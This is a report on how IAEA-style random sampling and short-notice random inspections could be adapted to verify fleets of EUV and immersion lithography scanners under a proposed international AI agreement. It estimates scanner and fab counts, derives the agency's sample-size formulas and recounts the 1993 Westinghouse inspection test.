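# Random Sampling and Short-Notice Inspections for Large Fleets of Chipmaking Scanners

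## Which machines and sites would inspectors have to cover?

Random sampling and short-notice inspections let an inspectorate monitor more items, at more sites, than its staff could examine one by one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has long used both. Some researchers now propose international agreements to limit AI development, which would face a similar problem of scale. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which chipmakers can produce only with very large machines called lithography scanners. A few thousand of the most capable scanners are spread across a few hundred factories, or "fabs". No inspectorate for scanners exists, and estimating what one could achieve requires counts of both the scanners and the fabs. Public sources don't give a clear count of either.

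The IAEA's method starts from a declaration in which a state with a safeguards agreement tells the agency what nuclear material it holds and where. The state then reports any changes. Plant operators keep the underlying accounts. About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by counting and measuring everything in the plant, and inspectors compare the resulting list with what they find there. Inspectors who come later in the year only have to account for what has changed since that inventory. Where a plant holds thousands of items, they check a random sample, using a formula that bases the sample size on the smallest loss they want to detect. These checks test only what the state has declared. Finding undeclared material takes other tools, as would finding undeclared scanners.

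### What proposals for AI agreements ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation). To enforce the ban, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from production onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Challenge inspections, whistleblowers and power-consumption data would help find hidden ones.

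An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives more detail on method. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that no declared chip leaves unnoticed. Monitoring fabs, where the chips are made, is one way to locate chips before the cameras start tracking them. The report describes a full inventory followed by continuous monitoring, and its executive summary gives no sampling rate and no schedule for fab visits.

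Both proposals focus on counting chips. The case for also counting scanners is mostly practical. A chip fits in a pocket, and an AI data centre holds thousands of them. A scanner weighs many tonnes, comes from one of very few makers and stays in service for decades. An inspectorate that knew where every capable scanner was and what it was doing could work out the maximum number of new chips anyone could make. Scanner counts would not cover chips already in circulation, so they could supplement chip counts but hardly replace them.

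### What a scanner does, and why there are three classes

A chip consists of patterned layers stacked on a silicon wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then shines light through or off a master pattern (the mask) and prints a smaller image of it onto the film. It then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next chip. Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in the Dutch scanner maker ASML's annual report for 2025.

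The scanner sets the size of the smallest feature that a fab can print in one exposure. The relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion, is

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

where CD is the smallest printable dimension, λ the wavelength of the light, NA the numerical aperture (how widely the optics gather light) and k₁ a factor for everything else in the process. Smaller features let a chipmaker pack in more transistors, so the history of the industry is largely one of shorter wavelengths and larger apertures.

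*Extreme ultraviolet (EUV)* scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). With an aperture of 0.33 and k₁ at 0.3, the formula gives features of about 12 nm; for the newest models, with an aperture of 0.55, it gives about 7 nm. Only ASML makes EUV scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one machine costs $150–400 million. EUV scanners also use far more electricity than immersion machines. ASML (2025) measured 1.26 megawatts for its main EUV production model and 0.17 megawatts for recent immersion machines.

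*Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV)* scanners use 193 nm light and keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to as much as 1.35. The same formula then gives about 43 nm. ASML dominates this class too, with Nikon of Japan a distant second.

*Older DUV* machines have no water between the lens and the wafer. The class includes dry scanners at 193 nm (argon fluoride, or ArF) and 248 nm (krypton fluoride, or KrF). For convenience, it also includes the 365 nm "i-line" machines, which ASML groups with its DUV products. ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell machines in this class.

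Inspectors would have to cover immersion scanners as well as EUV machines, because both can make advanced chips. A fab can expose the same layer two, three or four times with an immersion scanner, shifting the pattern each time, to print much finer features than a single pass allows. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute describe how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this technique, called multi-patterning, to make and sell 7 nm-generation chips in 2022 without EUV machines. For SMIC's next generation, 5 nm, they cite estimates that costs are 40–50 percent higher than those of the Taiwanese market leader TSMC, and that yields (the share of chips that work) are as low as 20 percent. A state that wanted AI chips badly enough would accept those costs and yields, so an agreement that covered only EUV machines would leave it a known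 way to make them.

Whether to include older DUV machines is harder to decide. Advanced chips need them for the many layers coarse enough for dry lithography, but so do nearly all other chips, including the sensors and power electronics in cars. Including these machines would multiply the number of machines and sites several times over, mostly by adding factories that could not print the critical layers of an AI chip. A sensible inspection scheme would therefore cover EUV and immersion DUV, with older DUV as an optional extension.

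### How many scanners are in use?

ASML publishes annual sales by machine class but no complete count of machines in use. TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* (2026) estimates how much lithography equipment is installed, but it is available only to paying clients. Others have to estimate the total by adding up annual sales and allowing for retired machines.

ASML says that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, so retirements reduce the count only slightly. For its emissions accounts, the company assumes a working life of 20 years. Resales distort the count more. Of the 327 lithography systems that ASML sold in 2025, 27 were used machines, which would be counted twice if inspectors simply added up annual sales. ASML also upgrades machines in the field, so a scanner may be more capable than its original model number suggests.

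The number of EUV scanners can be estimated fairly closely, and 400 is a fair central value for the end of 2026. By the end of 2022, ASML had shipped about 181 scanners of the types that fabs use for volume production. *Financial performance*, another part of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists 44 more in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If ASML shipped about 50 in 2023, the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 320. ASML planned to ship more than 60 in 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026), which would bring the total to about 385, plus some early machines from before volume production.

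Immersion DUV takes more guesswork. ASML (2010) announced that it had shipped more than 160 immersion systems by February of that year. It now ships about 130 a year. The rate in between is the weak point: if it climbed steadily from a few dozen a year to the present level, the average for 2010–2023 was around 80, or 1,120 machines in all. The estimate for ASML at the end of 2026 is then:

160 + 1,120 + (3 × 130) = 1,670

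Other makers add to this, though sources disagree on how much. The American Enterprise Institute gives ASML 90 percent of immersion shipments, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* cites an estimate of 98.7 percent. Scaling up by those shares and subtracting 5 percent for retirements gives 1,600 to 1,760 machines. If the average for the middle years was 60 or 100 instead of 80, the range widens to about 1,300–2,100. A central value of 1,600 is on the low side, but it gives a convenient total of 2,000 when EUV machines are included, and the data do not support finer precision.

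Negotiators would argue most about China's part of this fleet. Fedasiuk and Torres put it at "several hundred" immersion machines and estimate that Chinese buyers took close to 90 of the 129 that ASML sold in 2024. The larger figure in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) combines measuring equipment with scanners of every class, so it cannot serve as a count of either. China is also starting to build its own scanners. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has been running a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025, and a more recent, unconfirmed report concerns five Chinese-made machines. There are very few of these machines so far, but inspectors could not rely on ASML's delivery records to find them.

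Estimates of the number of older DUV machines are reliable only to an order of magnitude. ASML shipped its 1,000th KrF machine in April 2008, when 82 chipmakers were using them (ASML 2008). In 2024 it sold 152 KrF, 65 i-line and 28 dry ArF systems, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*. If it averaged 100 KrF machines a year from 2008 to 2025, and has always sold the other two types in the same proportion to KrF as in 2024, it has sold about 4,500 machines in total. Nikon and Canon now each have about 5 percent of the scanner market, according to the market-research report *Global ArF Immersion Lithography Machine Market 2026*, but both were much larger in earlier decades and many of their old machines still run. Including those machines, a rough estimate is 6,000, though anything from 4,000 to 10,000 is plausible.

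### How many fabs, and how many scanners in each?

The industry association SEMI keeps the standard lists of fabs, and its totals vary greatly depending on what counts as a fab. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists over 1,600 facilities, including more than 145 that do not exist yet. According to SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026), that total also includes research and pilot lines. Many of the facilities use smaller, older wafer sizes; SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* counts 227 high-volume fabs for 200 mm wafers alone.

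EUV and modern immersion scanners print on 300 mm wafers, so the relevant list is much shorter. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers 424 fabs and production lines, from planning to closure, and also includes research and pilot facilities. If about 9 percent are still planned, as in the wider list, some 385 would exist today. The planned share is probably higher, because this forecast runs to 2031. Other fabs make power chips or sensors and do not need immersion. SEMI's public summary does not give their number, so this report's estimate is a judgement that about 200 fabs have at least one EUV or immersion scanner, within a range of 150 to 350.

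The list would also change often. In the quarter before the latest edition, SEMI's analysts made 166 updates to 163 fabs and lines, added 14 and recorded one closure. An inspectorate would need its own register and someone to keep it current.

With 2,000 scanners in 200 fabs, the average is 10 per fab. The estimates used in the calculations, all for late 2026, are these:

| Quantity | Plausible range | Central value |
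|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 350–420 | 400 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | 1,300–2,100 | 1,600 |
| EUV and immersion together | 1,650–2,500 | 2,000 |
| Older DUV machines | 4,000–10,000 | 6,000 |
| Fabs with EUV or immersion scanners | 150–350 | 200 |
| Scanners per fab, for a fleet of 2,000 | 6–13 | 10 |

Adding older DUV machines would raise the fleet to about 8,000 and the number of sites to perhaps 1,400, an average of just under 6 machines per site.

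The number of machines varies widely around the average of 10. *Semiconductor Math*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that one leading-edge production line needs 20 or more EUV scanners, because each wafer goes through EUV exposure about 20 times. A pilot line may have only one. Ownership is also uneven. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC*, reported the company's own estimate that it held about half of all active EUV scanners. In early 2023, a list of places with EUV machines, or plans for them, had about twenty entries, though "TSMC Taiwan" and "Samsung Korea" each covered several sites.

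In an invented but reasonable split, the 400 EUV scanners are in 30 fabs, each of which also has 20 immersion scanners. Those 30 fabs then hold 1,000 machines, about 33 each, and the other 170 fabs share the remaining 1,000, about 6 each. Half of the fleet would be in 15 percent of the fabs. An inspector who picked a fab at random would usually visit a small one, but picking a scanner at random would give an even chance of visiting one of the 30 large fabs.

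## How does the IAEA decide how many items to check?

To set the size of a random sample, the IAEA first calculates how many items a state would have to empty to cause the smallest loss that inspectors want to detect. It then calculates how large the sample has to be to include at least one of those items.

The IAEA counts losses in *significant quantities*. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines one as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in processing. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, to contain 75 kg of uranium-235.

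Suppose a fuel fabrication plant stores 300 finished fuel assemblies, each with a realistic 450 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Each assembly then holds 18 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 4.17 assemblies' worth, so a state would have to empty five assemblies to get that much. Five is the goal number, D, which is the smallest number of defects that inspectors aim to detect. D is always rounded up, because four assemblies would leave the state short.

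### From the chance of a miss to a sample size

Inspectors draw n items at random from a stratum of N items and never draw the same item twice. If D of the items are defects, the exact chance that the sample contains none of them is

P(no defect) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is one case of what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. It is hard to solve for n in this form, but it becomes easier if one follows the defects instead of the draws. A sample of n leaves N − n items unchecked. The chance that one particular defect is among them is (N − n)/N. If it is, the chance that another defect is also among them is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on until all D defects have escaped. Multiplying these chances gives

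P(no defect) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

With 300 assemblies, five defects and a sample of 39, the calculation is

261/300 × 260/299 × 259/298 × 258/297 × 257/296 = 0.496

Inspectors who check 39 assemblies therefore have a chance of just over 50 percent of drawing at least one of the five empty ones.

The five factors are nearly equal, falling only from 0.870 to 0.868. The IAEA's approximation treats them all as equal to the first, which turns the product into (1 − n/N)^D. Since the first factor is the largest, this slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so any error makes the sample too big rather than too small. The last step is to choose β, the chance of missing every defect that the agency is willing to accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^D equal to β and solving for n gives the agency's formula:

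n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

The glossary lists three common verification levels, which correspond to detection probabilities (1 − β) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For the 300 assemblies, they work out as follows:

| Verification level | β | Sample from the formula | Smallest sample that is exactly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 0.8 | 14 | 14 |
| Medium (0.5) | 0.5 | 39 | 39 |
| High (0.9) | 0.1 | 111 | 110 |

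The approximation adds one unnecessary check at the high level and none at the other two. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (2016), showed that in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample is zero to three items smaller than the IAEA's. They recommend the exact method where samples are expensive. South Korea's safeguards institute, KINAC, also found that the IAEA method overestimates the sample size, and has been working on an exact solution for its national inspections. For most purposes the difference is too small to matter. A 1982 IAEA manual contains a closer approximation, n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1), which gives the correct 110 at the high level.

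The agency chooses the detection probability as part of its safeguards approach for each state. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the goal for low-enriched uranium as a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year. A state considering diversion would therefore face even odds of exposure, and the IAEA hopes that the risk of early detection will deter it.

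All these figures assume that a single defect in the sample counts as detection. According to the 1982 manual, this rule keeps the sample as small as possible. If inspectors tolerated one or two defects as clerical errors, they would need a larger sample to reach the same detection probability. Detection in this sense only starts an inquiry. Inspectors may then draw a follow-up sample, for which the glossary has a separate type of plan, or the operator may have to correct its records before another inspection.

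### Why the sample grows with the stratum

An opinion pollster needs about 1,000 respondents whether a country has 5 million people or 300 million, because a poll estimates a proportion. Inspectors are looking for a fixed number of defects, and five defects are much harder to find among 3,000 assemblies than among 300. The number of checks therefore rises in step with the number of items. The share of the stratum that inspectors have to check depends only on D and β:

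| Goal number (D) | Low (0.2) | Medium (0.5) | High (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 29.3% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 12.9% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Sampling barely reduces the number of checks when a single defect matters, because inspectors must check 90 percent of the items to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. Sampling helps more when a state would need material from many items to reach the goal amount. The agency fixes that amount, so the number of items needed, D, depends on how much material each one holds.

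The formula also treats every item in a stratum as holding the same amount, though the amounts are rarely identical. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modelled a state that empties the fewest items it can from a stratum whose contents vary. In the invented plant, if a few of the assemblies held 19 kg of uranium-235 instead of 18, the state could get 76 kg from four of them and stop there. The medium sample of 39 would then have only a 43 percent chance of detecting the loss, and inspectors would need to check 48 items to bring it back to 50 percent.

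### Why small losses need precise instruments

A state can remove some or all of the material in an item, and the glossary sorts defects by how much is missing. In a *gross defect*, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a *partial defect*, some fraction of it remains. In a *bias defect*, only a small fraction is missing.

Taking less from each item means tampering with more items, and a random sample is then more likely to include one of them. For the 300 assemblies and a 50 percent detection probability, the numbers are:

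| Share taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected (D) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 39 |
| Half | 9 | 23 |
| 10% | 42 | 5 |
| 2% | 209 | 1 |

In this table, taking a little from many assemblies looks like a poor strategy for a state, but inspectors will catch it only if their checks can reveal the loss. They can find a missing assembly by counting, but to find one with half its uranium gone, they need at least a scale or a radiation detector. The trade journal NEI Magazine puts the typical error of non-destructive measurements, such as counting neutrons or gamma rays, at 1–10 percent. For bias defects, inspectors send a small sample of the material to a laboratory, where chemical analysis can reduce the error to 0.1–1 percent. This is slower and more expensive, and it is only possible when someone can open the item.

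Every measurement has some error, so inspectors need a rule for how far a measurement must differ from the declared value to raise an alarm. One common rule sets the threshold at three standard deviations of the measurement error. With an instrument whose standard deviation is 5 percent, an item would have to measure at least 15 percent below its declared content. An alarm would be practically certain if half the uranium were missing, but the chance would be only 16 percent if 10 percent were missing, and less than half a percent if 2 percent were missing.

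If the state took 10 percent from each of 42 assemblies, five checks with this instrument would have about an 11 percent chance of detecting it, instead of 50 percent. Inspectors would need about 31 checks to get back to 50 percent.

They could instead lower the threshold, but that would cause more *false alarms*, which are results that indicate missing material when nothing is missing. According to the glossary, the agency generally keeps the probability of a false alarm small, for example 1 percent. Inspectors have to investigate each alarm, and honest operators who were often accused would soon stop cooperating. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of measurements. If each of 39 measurements had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 32 percent. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, counting only shortfalls, the chance is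 about 0.13 percent for each measurement and about 5 percent for at least one false alarm in 39.

### Splitting the sample between quick and precise methods

Precise measurements take too long to use on the whole sample, and quick ones miss small losses. The agency therefore usually follows a *nested plan*, which divides the sample among two or three methods and uses the most precise one as little as possible.

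Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, worked out such a plan for a pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 fuel pins and contains 2 kg of plutonium, so four assemblies hold one significant quantity. The inspectors have three instruments. The simplest is an optical viewer that shows the ultraviolet glow of spent fuel under water. An experienced inspector needs three seconds per assembly with it, but the calculation assumes that it detects a defect only if every pin is missing. A digital version takes a minute and detects a loss of 30 percent or more of the pins. The most precise instrument, a gamma-ray tomograph, detects even one missing pin but takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into it.

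The plan has to work whichever way the state removes the plutonium. For a 90 percent detection probability, three cases determine the numbers:

| Pins removed from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Instruments that reveal the loss | Checks needed with those instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |
| 95 | 5 | Digital viewer, tomograph | 922 |
| 28 | 14 | Tomograph | 379 |

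If a state removed every pin from the assemblies it tampered with, 1,094 checks with the simple viewer would be enough. But the state could fool that viewer by leaving one pin in each assembly, though it would then have to tamper with five assemblies instead of four. Inspectors therefore have to use the digital viewer or the tomograph for 922 of the checks. The state could also take only 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just under the number the digital viewer can detect, so 379 of the 922 checks have to use the tomograph. That leaves 543 checks for the digital viewer and 172 for the simple one.

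Measurement alone would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, including 44 with the tomograph. Krieger and colleagues call this unrealistic. If the agency accepted a 50 percent detection probability, the plan would shrink to 398 checks and 17 hours.

Their calculations show that cutting back on the slow measurements can leave inspectors with little chance of detection. A plan with 10 quick looks, 65 digital ones and 25 tomograph measurements guarantees a detection probability of only 13 percent. In another example, inspectors check all 2,000 assemblies in a pond, but use the tomograph for only 20 and the simple viewer for the rest. Their chance of detecting a state that leaves one pin in each assembly is under 3 percent.

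These plans assume that the state removes the same number of pins from every assembly it tampers with. Krieger and colleagues also tried a mixture, with 4 pins missing from each of 21 assemblies and 30 missing from each of 10 others. A plan designed for a detection probability of 50 percent achieved 85 or 91 percent, depending on the order in which inspectors used the instruments. Equal removal may therefore be the hardest case for inspectors, but this is only one example, and the researchers leave the general question open.

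### What happens when a check can miss a defect

The instruments in the spent-fuel example either always reveal a defect of a given size or never do, but most real checks are less predictable. The glossary therefore separates the selection probability, the chance that the sample includes a defect, from the identification probability, the chance that the check then reveals it. According to the glossary, the detection probability may fall short of the stated verification level because a check can miss a defect that is in the sample.

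If each check of a defective item independently succeeds with probability p, then

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p × n/N)^D

For the 300 assemblies and five defects, the detection probabilities are:

| Sample | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (low) | 21% | 17% | 11% |
| 39 (medium) | 50% | 42% | 29% |
| 111 (high) | 90% | 83% | 64% |

Inspectors can make up for these misses with a larger sample. When p is 0.5, they have to double the sample, which at the high level means checking 222 of the 300 assemblies.

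A larger sample helps only if each check is an independent chance to recognise the defect. Suppose the state replaces the missing assemblies with identical dummies, and there is a 20 percent chance that the dummies are good enough to pass the inspectors' test every time. The detection probability can then never exceed 80 percent, even if inspectors check all 300 assemblies. Measurement errors can have the same effect. A badly calibrated instrument may read too high for every item, and repeating the measurement will not correct the error. Burr and three co-authors (2016) included such shared errors in the calculation for item-by-item tests, which had previously treated all measurement errors as independent.

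Other researchers use simulation to assess how well real inspections perform. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, by Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), describes how to estimate an inspection's detection probability after it has taken place. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), a joint study by the IAEA and US institutions, used typical inspection data to test the agency's standard assumptions. Its results suggest that the value of partial-defect measurements depends in complicated ways on how the state spreads the loss. Researchers in the study also removed plates one by one from research-reactor fuel and recorded how a handheld detector responded. Such evidence is better than an assumed value of p, and an inspectorate for any other kind of item would have to collect its own.

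### Two ways to use a measurement

Checking whether a seal is intact is an *attributes test* because the answer is yes or no. Weighing a container is a *variables test* because it gives a number, which inspectors compare with the declared value. They can use that number in two ways.

The simpler way is to turn the measurement back into a yes-or-no answer by counting an item as a defect if its difference from the declaration exceeds the threshold. The IAEA calls this a variables test in attribute mode, and the sample-size formula still applies. The 1982 IAEA manual gives an example from a fuel fabrication plant with 12,000 containers of feed material, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. A state that emptied whole containers would need to empty 75 of them, and for that number the formula gives 470 quick attributes tests. The manual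 then assumes that those tests overlook any loss smaller than 20 percent of a container, so a state could avoid detection by them if it took just under 4 kg from each of about 375 containers. To guard against this, inspectors also make 96 precise measurements.

The other way is to combine all the differences into one number, which the IAEA calls the *D statistic* (it has nothing to do with the goal number D). Inspectors add up the differences between declared and measured values in the sample and scale the total up to the whole stratum:

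D statistic = (N/n) × sum of (declared value − measured value)

If nothing is missing, random errors tend to cancel out and the result is close to zero. If the state has taken a little from many items, the small differences are all in the same direction and add up.

For example, a state could obtain 75 kg of uranium-235 by taking 1.4 percent from each of the 300 assemblies. If inspectors measured 39 of them with an instrument that has a random error of 2 percent, they would have only a 34 percent chance of seeing a difference above the three-standard-deviation threshold of 6 percent. The average of the 39 measurements has a random error of only about 0.3 percent, so a test of the D statistic with the same three-standard-deviation rule would detect the loss with a probability of about 91 percent.

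That advantage disappears if the errors are not independent. If the instrument also has a calibration error that is the same for all 39 measurements, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the detection probability of the D statistic falls from 91 percent to about 5 percent. Taking more measurements would hardly help, because averaging does not remove an error that they all share.

Burr and colleagues compared item-by-item tests with the D statistic for a stratum of 200 items, of which inspectors measure 30. With 20 falsified items, both methods had a detection probability of 17 percent. With 40, the probability was 6 percent for item-by-item tests and 14 percent for the D statistic. The sample is almost certain to include some of the 40, so nearly all of the missed detections come from failing to identify falsification in the measurements. The measurement errors in this example were large,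 and spreading the loss over more items made each falsification harder to recognise.

The IAEA's sampling plans have traditionally assumed item-by-item tests only. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines the effect of adding the D statistic, including whether inspectors could then take smaller samples. This approach is more promising for bulk material such as uranium powder, where a state can take a little from every container, than for items that are either present or missing.

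### One stratum at a time

The IAEA applies the formula separately to each stratum at a facility, rather than drawing one sample from all the world's fuel assemblies.

The plant in the 1982 manual has seven strata with 67,730 items in total. The formula gives 994 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg of uranium, and nearly all of them fall in two strata. A stratum of 12,000 containers with 20 kg each gets 470 checks, and a stratum of 47,760 items with 5 kg each gets 475. Each of these two strata holds about 240 tonnes of uranium. The five smaller strata get between 3 and 15 checks each.

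The manual shows that a state can't lower its risk of detection by taking a little from each of several strata instead of the whole goal amount from one. If the state takes a share s of the goal amount from one stratum, the chance that inspectors miss the loss there is β^s. To avoid detection, the state has to go unnoticed in every stratum, so the chances multiply and the exponents add up. Because the shares sum to 1, the overall chance of a miss is still β. In one of the manual's examples, the state takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and another 300 kg from three others. Inspectors have a 30 percent chance of missing the loss in each of the large strata, but the chance that they miss it everywhere is 4.4 percent, within the 5 percent that the plan allows.

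The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the state chooses the best way to spread its diversion and the inspectors choose the best response. This gives almost the same sample sizes for the two large strata, 479 and 477 instead of 470 and 475.

Rounding can push the detection probability slightly below its target, because a state cannot tamper with a fraction of an item. Krieger and colleagues calculated separate sampling plans for two groups of spent fuel assemblies in the same pond, each designed for a 90 percent detection probability. If a state took 2 kg of plutonium from one group and 6 kg from the other, the overall probability of detection would be 88 percent. A few extra measurements in each group brought it back to 90 percent for all the combinations in their main test.

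Pooling the strata of many plants into one list would save work only if the IAEA accepted a larger goal number for the whole list than for each plant. Otherwise the share of items to check would stay the same, because it depends only on D and β, and one list of 3,000 identical assemblies would require about as many checks as ten lists of 300. The IAEA also has to reach a conclusion about each state, and a sample from a worldwide list might include only a handful of items from any one of them. Inspectors would have to travel to many plants for a few checks each, and they could check only the items there when they arrived, so the timing of visits would matter. A worldwide sample of scanners would therefore use the IAEA's formula in a way the agency does not.

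## How do short-notice random inspections work at fuel fabrication plants?

A random sample can include only the items that are on site when inspectors draw it. This hardly matters at a spent fuel pond, where assemblies stay for years, but a fuel fabrication plant receives uranium and ships finished fuel all year. Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Considerations for Coated Particle Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2022) outlines the process. The uranium usually arrives as uranium hexafluoride in large cylinders, and the plant converts it into uranium dioxide pellets about 1 cm wide and 1 cm high. Workers stack the pellets in metal tubes to make fuel rods, then fit the rods into a frame to make an assembly. The assembly may leave for a reactor within days.

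*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) describes a large plant that handled about 1,000 assemblies in six months and had about 160 in store when inspectors arrived. At that rate, inspectors who came only for the annual inventory would find about 160 of 2,000 assemblies, or 8 percent of the year's output. Extra visits on fixed dates would raise that share, but the operator would know which assemblies would be gone before each visit, and a state could take uranium from those.

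The IAEA could station an inspector at the plant permanently, or the operator could hold every item until the next visit. At gas centrifuge enrichment plants, the agency chose the second option. Boyer and colleagues describe a routine of 11 interim inspections and one full inventory check a year, with a nominal holding time of 30 days, so that nearly every cylinder is still there when inspectors arrive. This works but ties up a month's production.

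### An idea from an enrichment plant

Short-notice random inspections (SNRIs) require neither a resident inspector nor a month-long hold. L. M. Brenner suggested the idea in 1983, and Gordon and Sanborn of Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the theory a year later in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*. They developed it for the Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio, which was going to ship all its enriched and depleted uranium to American sites that were not eligible for IAEA safeguards. If inspectors missed a cylinder at Portsmouth, they could not check it at its destination. Gordon and Sanborn derived a formula for the probability of detecting a loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 if inspectors visited only intermittently.

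Surprise visits already had a precedent at centrifuge plants. In March 1983, after more than two years of talks, the countries with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates agreed on a safeguards approach under which operators would let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, sometimes without warning of the visit. That access was mainly for detecting highly enriched uranium. Gordon and Sanborn applied the idea of surprise visits to ordinary accounting checks.

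Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler (1991), in *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)*, described a general purpose for the method that did not depend on centrifuges. It should let the IAEA make technically valid statements about a plant's receipts and shipments where it cannot have a resident inspector. They also examined how the conditions for using SNRIs might change under other kinds of operation. By then the IAEA was already trying SNRIs at an American fuel fabrication plant.

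In the IAEA's glossary, an unannounced inspection comes with no notice, a short-notice inspection comes with less notice than the safeguards agreement normally requires, and a random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date. An SNRI is both short-notice and random, and may also be unannounced.

### Three conditions for judging a year's output from a few visits

Inspectors who make a handful of visits want to draw a conclusion about everything the plant received or produced, including items that came and went while they were away. According to Fishbone and colleagues, three conditions have to hold:

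- Every item must be available for selection.
- The operator must declare how much nuclear material each item holds before knowing which items inspectors will check.
- The operator must not alter or swap an item after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

The *residence time* and the random dates together meet the first condition. The residence time is a fixed period, say seven days, for which the operator agrees to keep each assembly in store after declaring it. Inspectors who arrive on a random day therefore find the last seven days' production still in store. Most of the year's assemblies will never be in store during a visit, but the operator cannot tell in advance which ones will be.

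The possible inspection dates also have to be close enough together that every assembly is on site for at least one of them. If inspectors only ever came on Mondays and the residence time were four days, an assembly declared on a Tuesday could leave on Saturday with no risk of inspection. A state that noticed the pattern would tamper with Tuesday's assemblies.

The *mailbox* meets the second condition. It is a place under the IAEA's control where the operator submits data every day and cannot change them afterwards, so a state that wants to pass off a dummy assembly as a real one has to make the false declaration before it knows whether inspectors will come. Without the mailbox, an operator could wait until inspectors arrived before deciding what to put on the inventory list.

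The mailbox would not work if inspectors gave long notice. Plants that handle low-enriched uranium, up to 5 percent uranium-235, normally get one week's notice of a routine inspection. If assemblies also stayed in store for a week, every assembly declared before the notice could have left by the time inspectors arrived. The operator would have declared all the remaining assemblies knowing that a visit was coming. The standard safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice, and SNRIs rely on this kind of exception.

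The third condition depends on what inspectors do after they arrive. They can put temporary seals on the items they chose, so that nobody can open or exchange them before the measurement. The weak point is the time between the inspectors' arrival and the sealing. For enrichment plants, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras to show whether anyone removed cylinders from the process during that time.

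### The Westinghouse test

From March to August 1993, the IAEA tested short-notice random inspections at a Westinghouse plant in Columbia, South Carolina, which makes fuel assemblies from natural and low-enriched uranium. By agreement, inspectors verified only the incoming cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and the outgoing finished assemblies, not the powder, pellets and scrap in between.

The mailbox was a desktop computer inside a sealed aluminium box. Westinghouse's staff could reach the floppy-disk drive but not the keyboard. Staff switched the machine on daily and inserted a disk with the latest changes, and the computer added its own date to every entry. As a backup, they faxed the data to Vienna. They reported four types of event: births, changes, deaths and shipments. An assembly was "born" when the plant finished it and "died" when workers packed it for transport. In six months,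 the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 assemblies.

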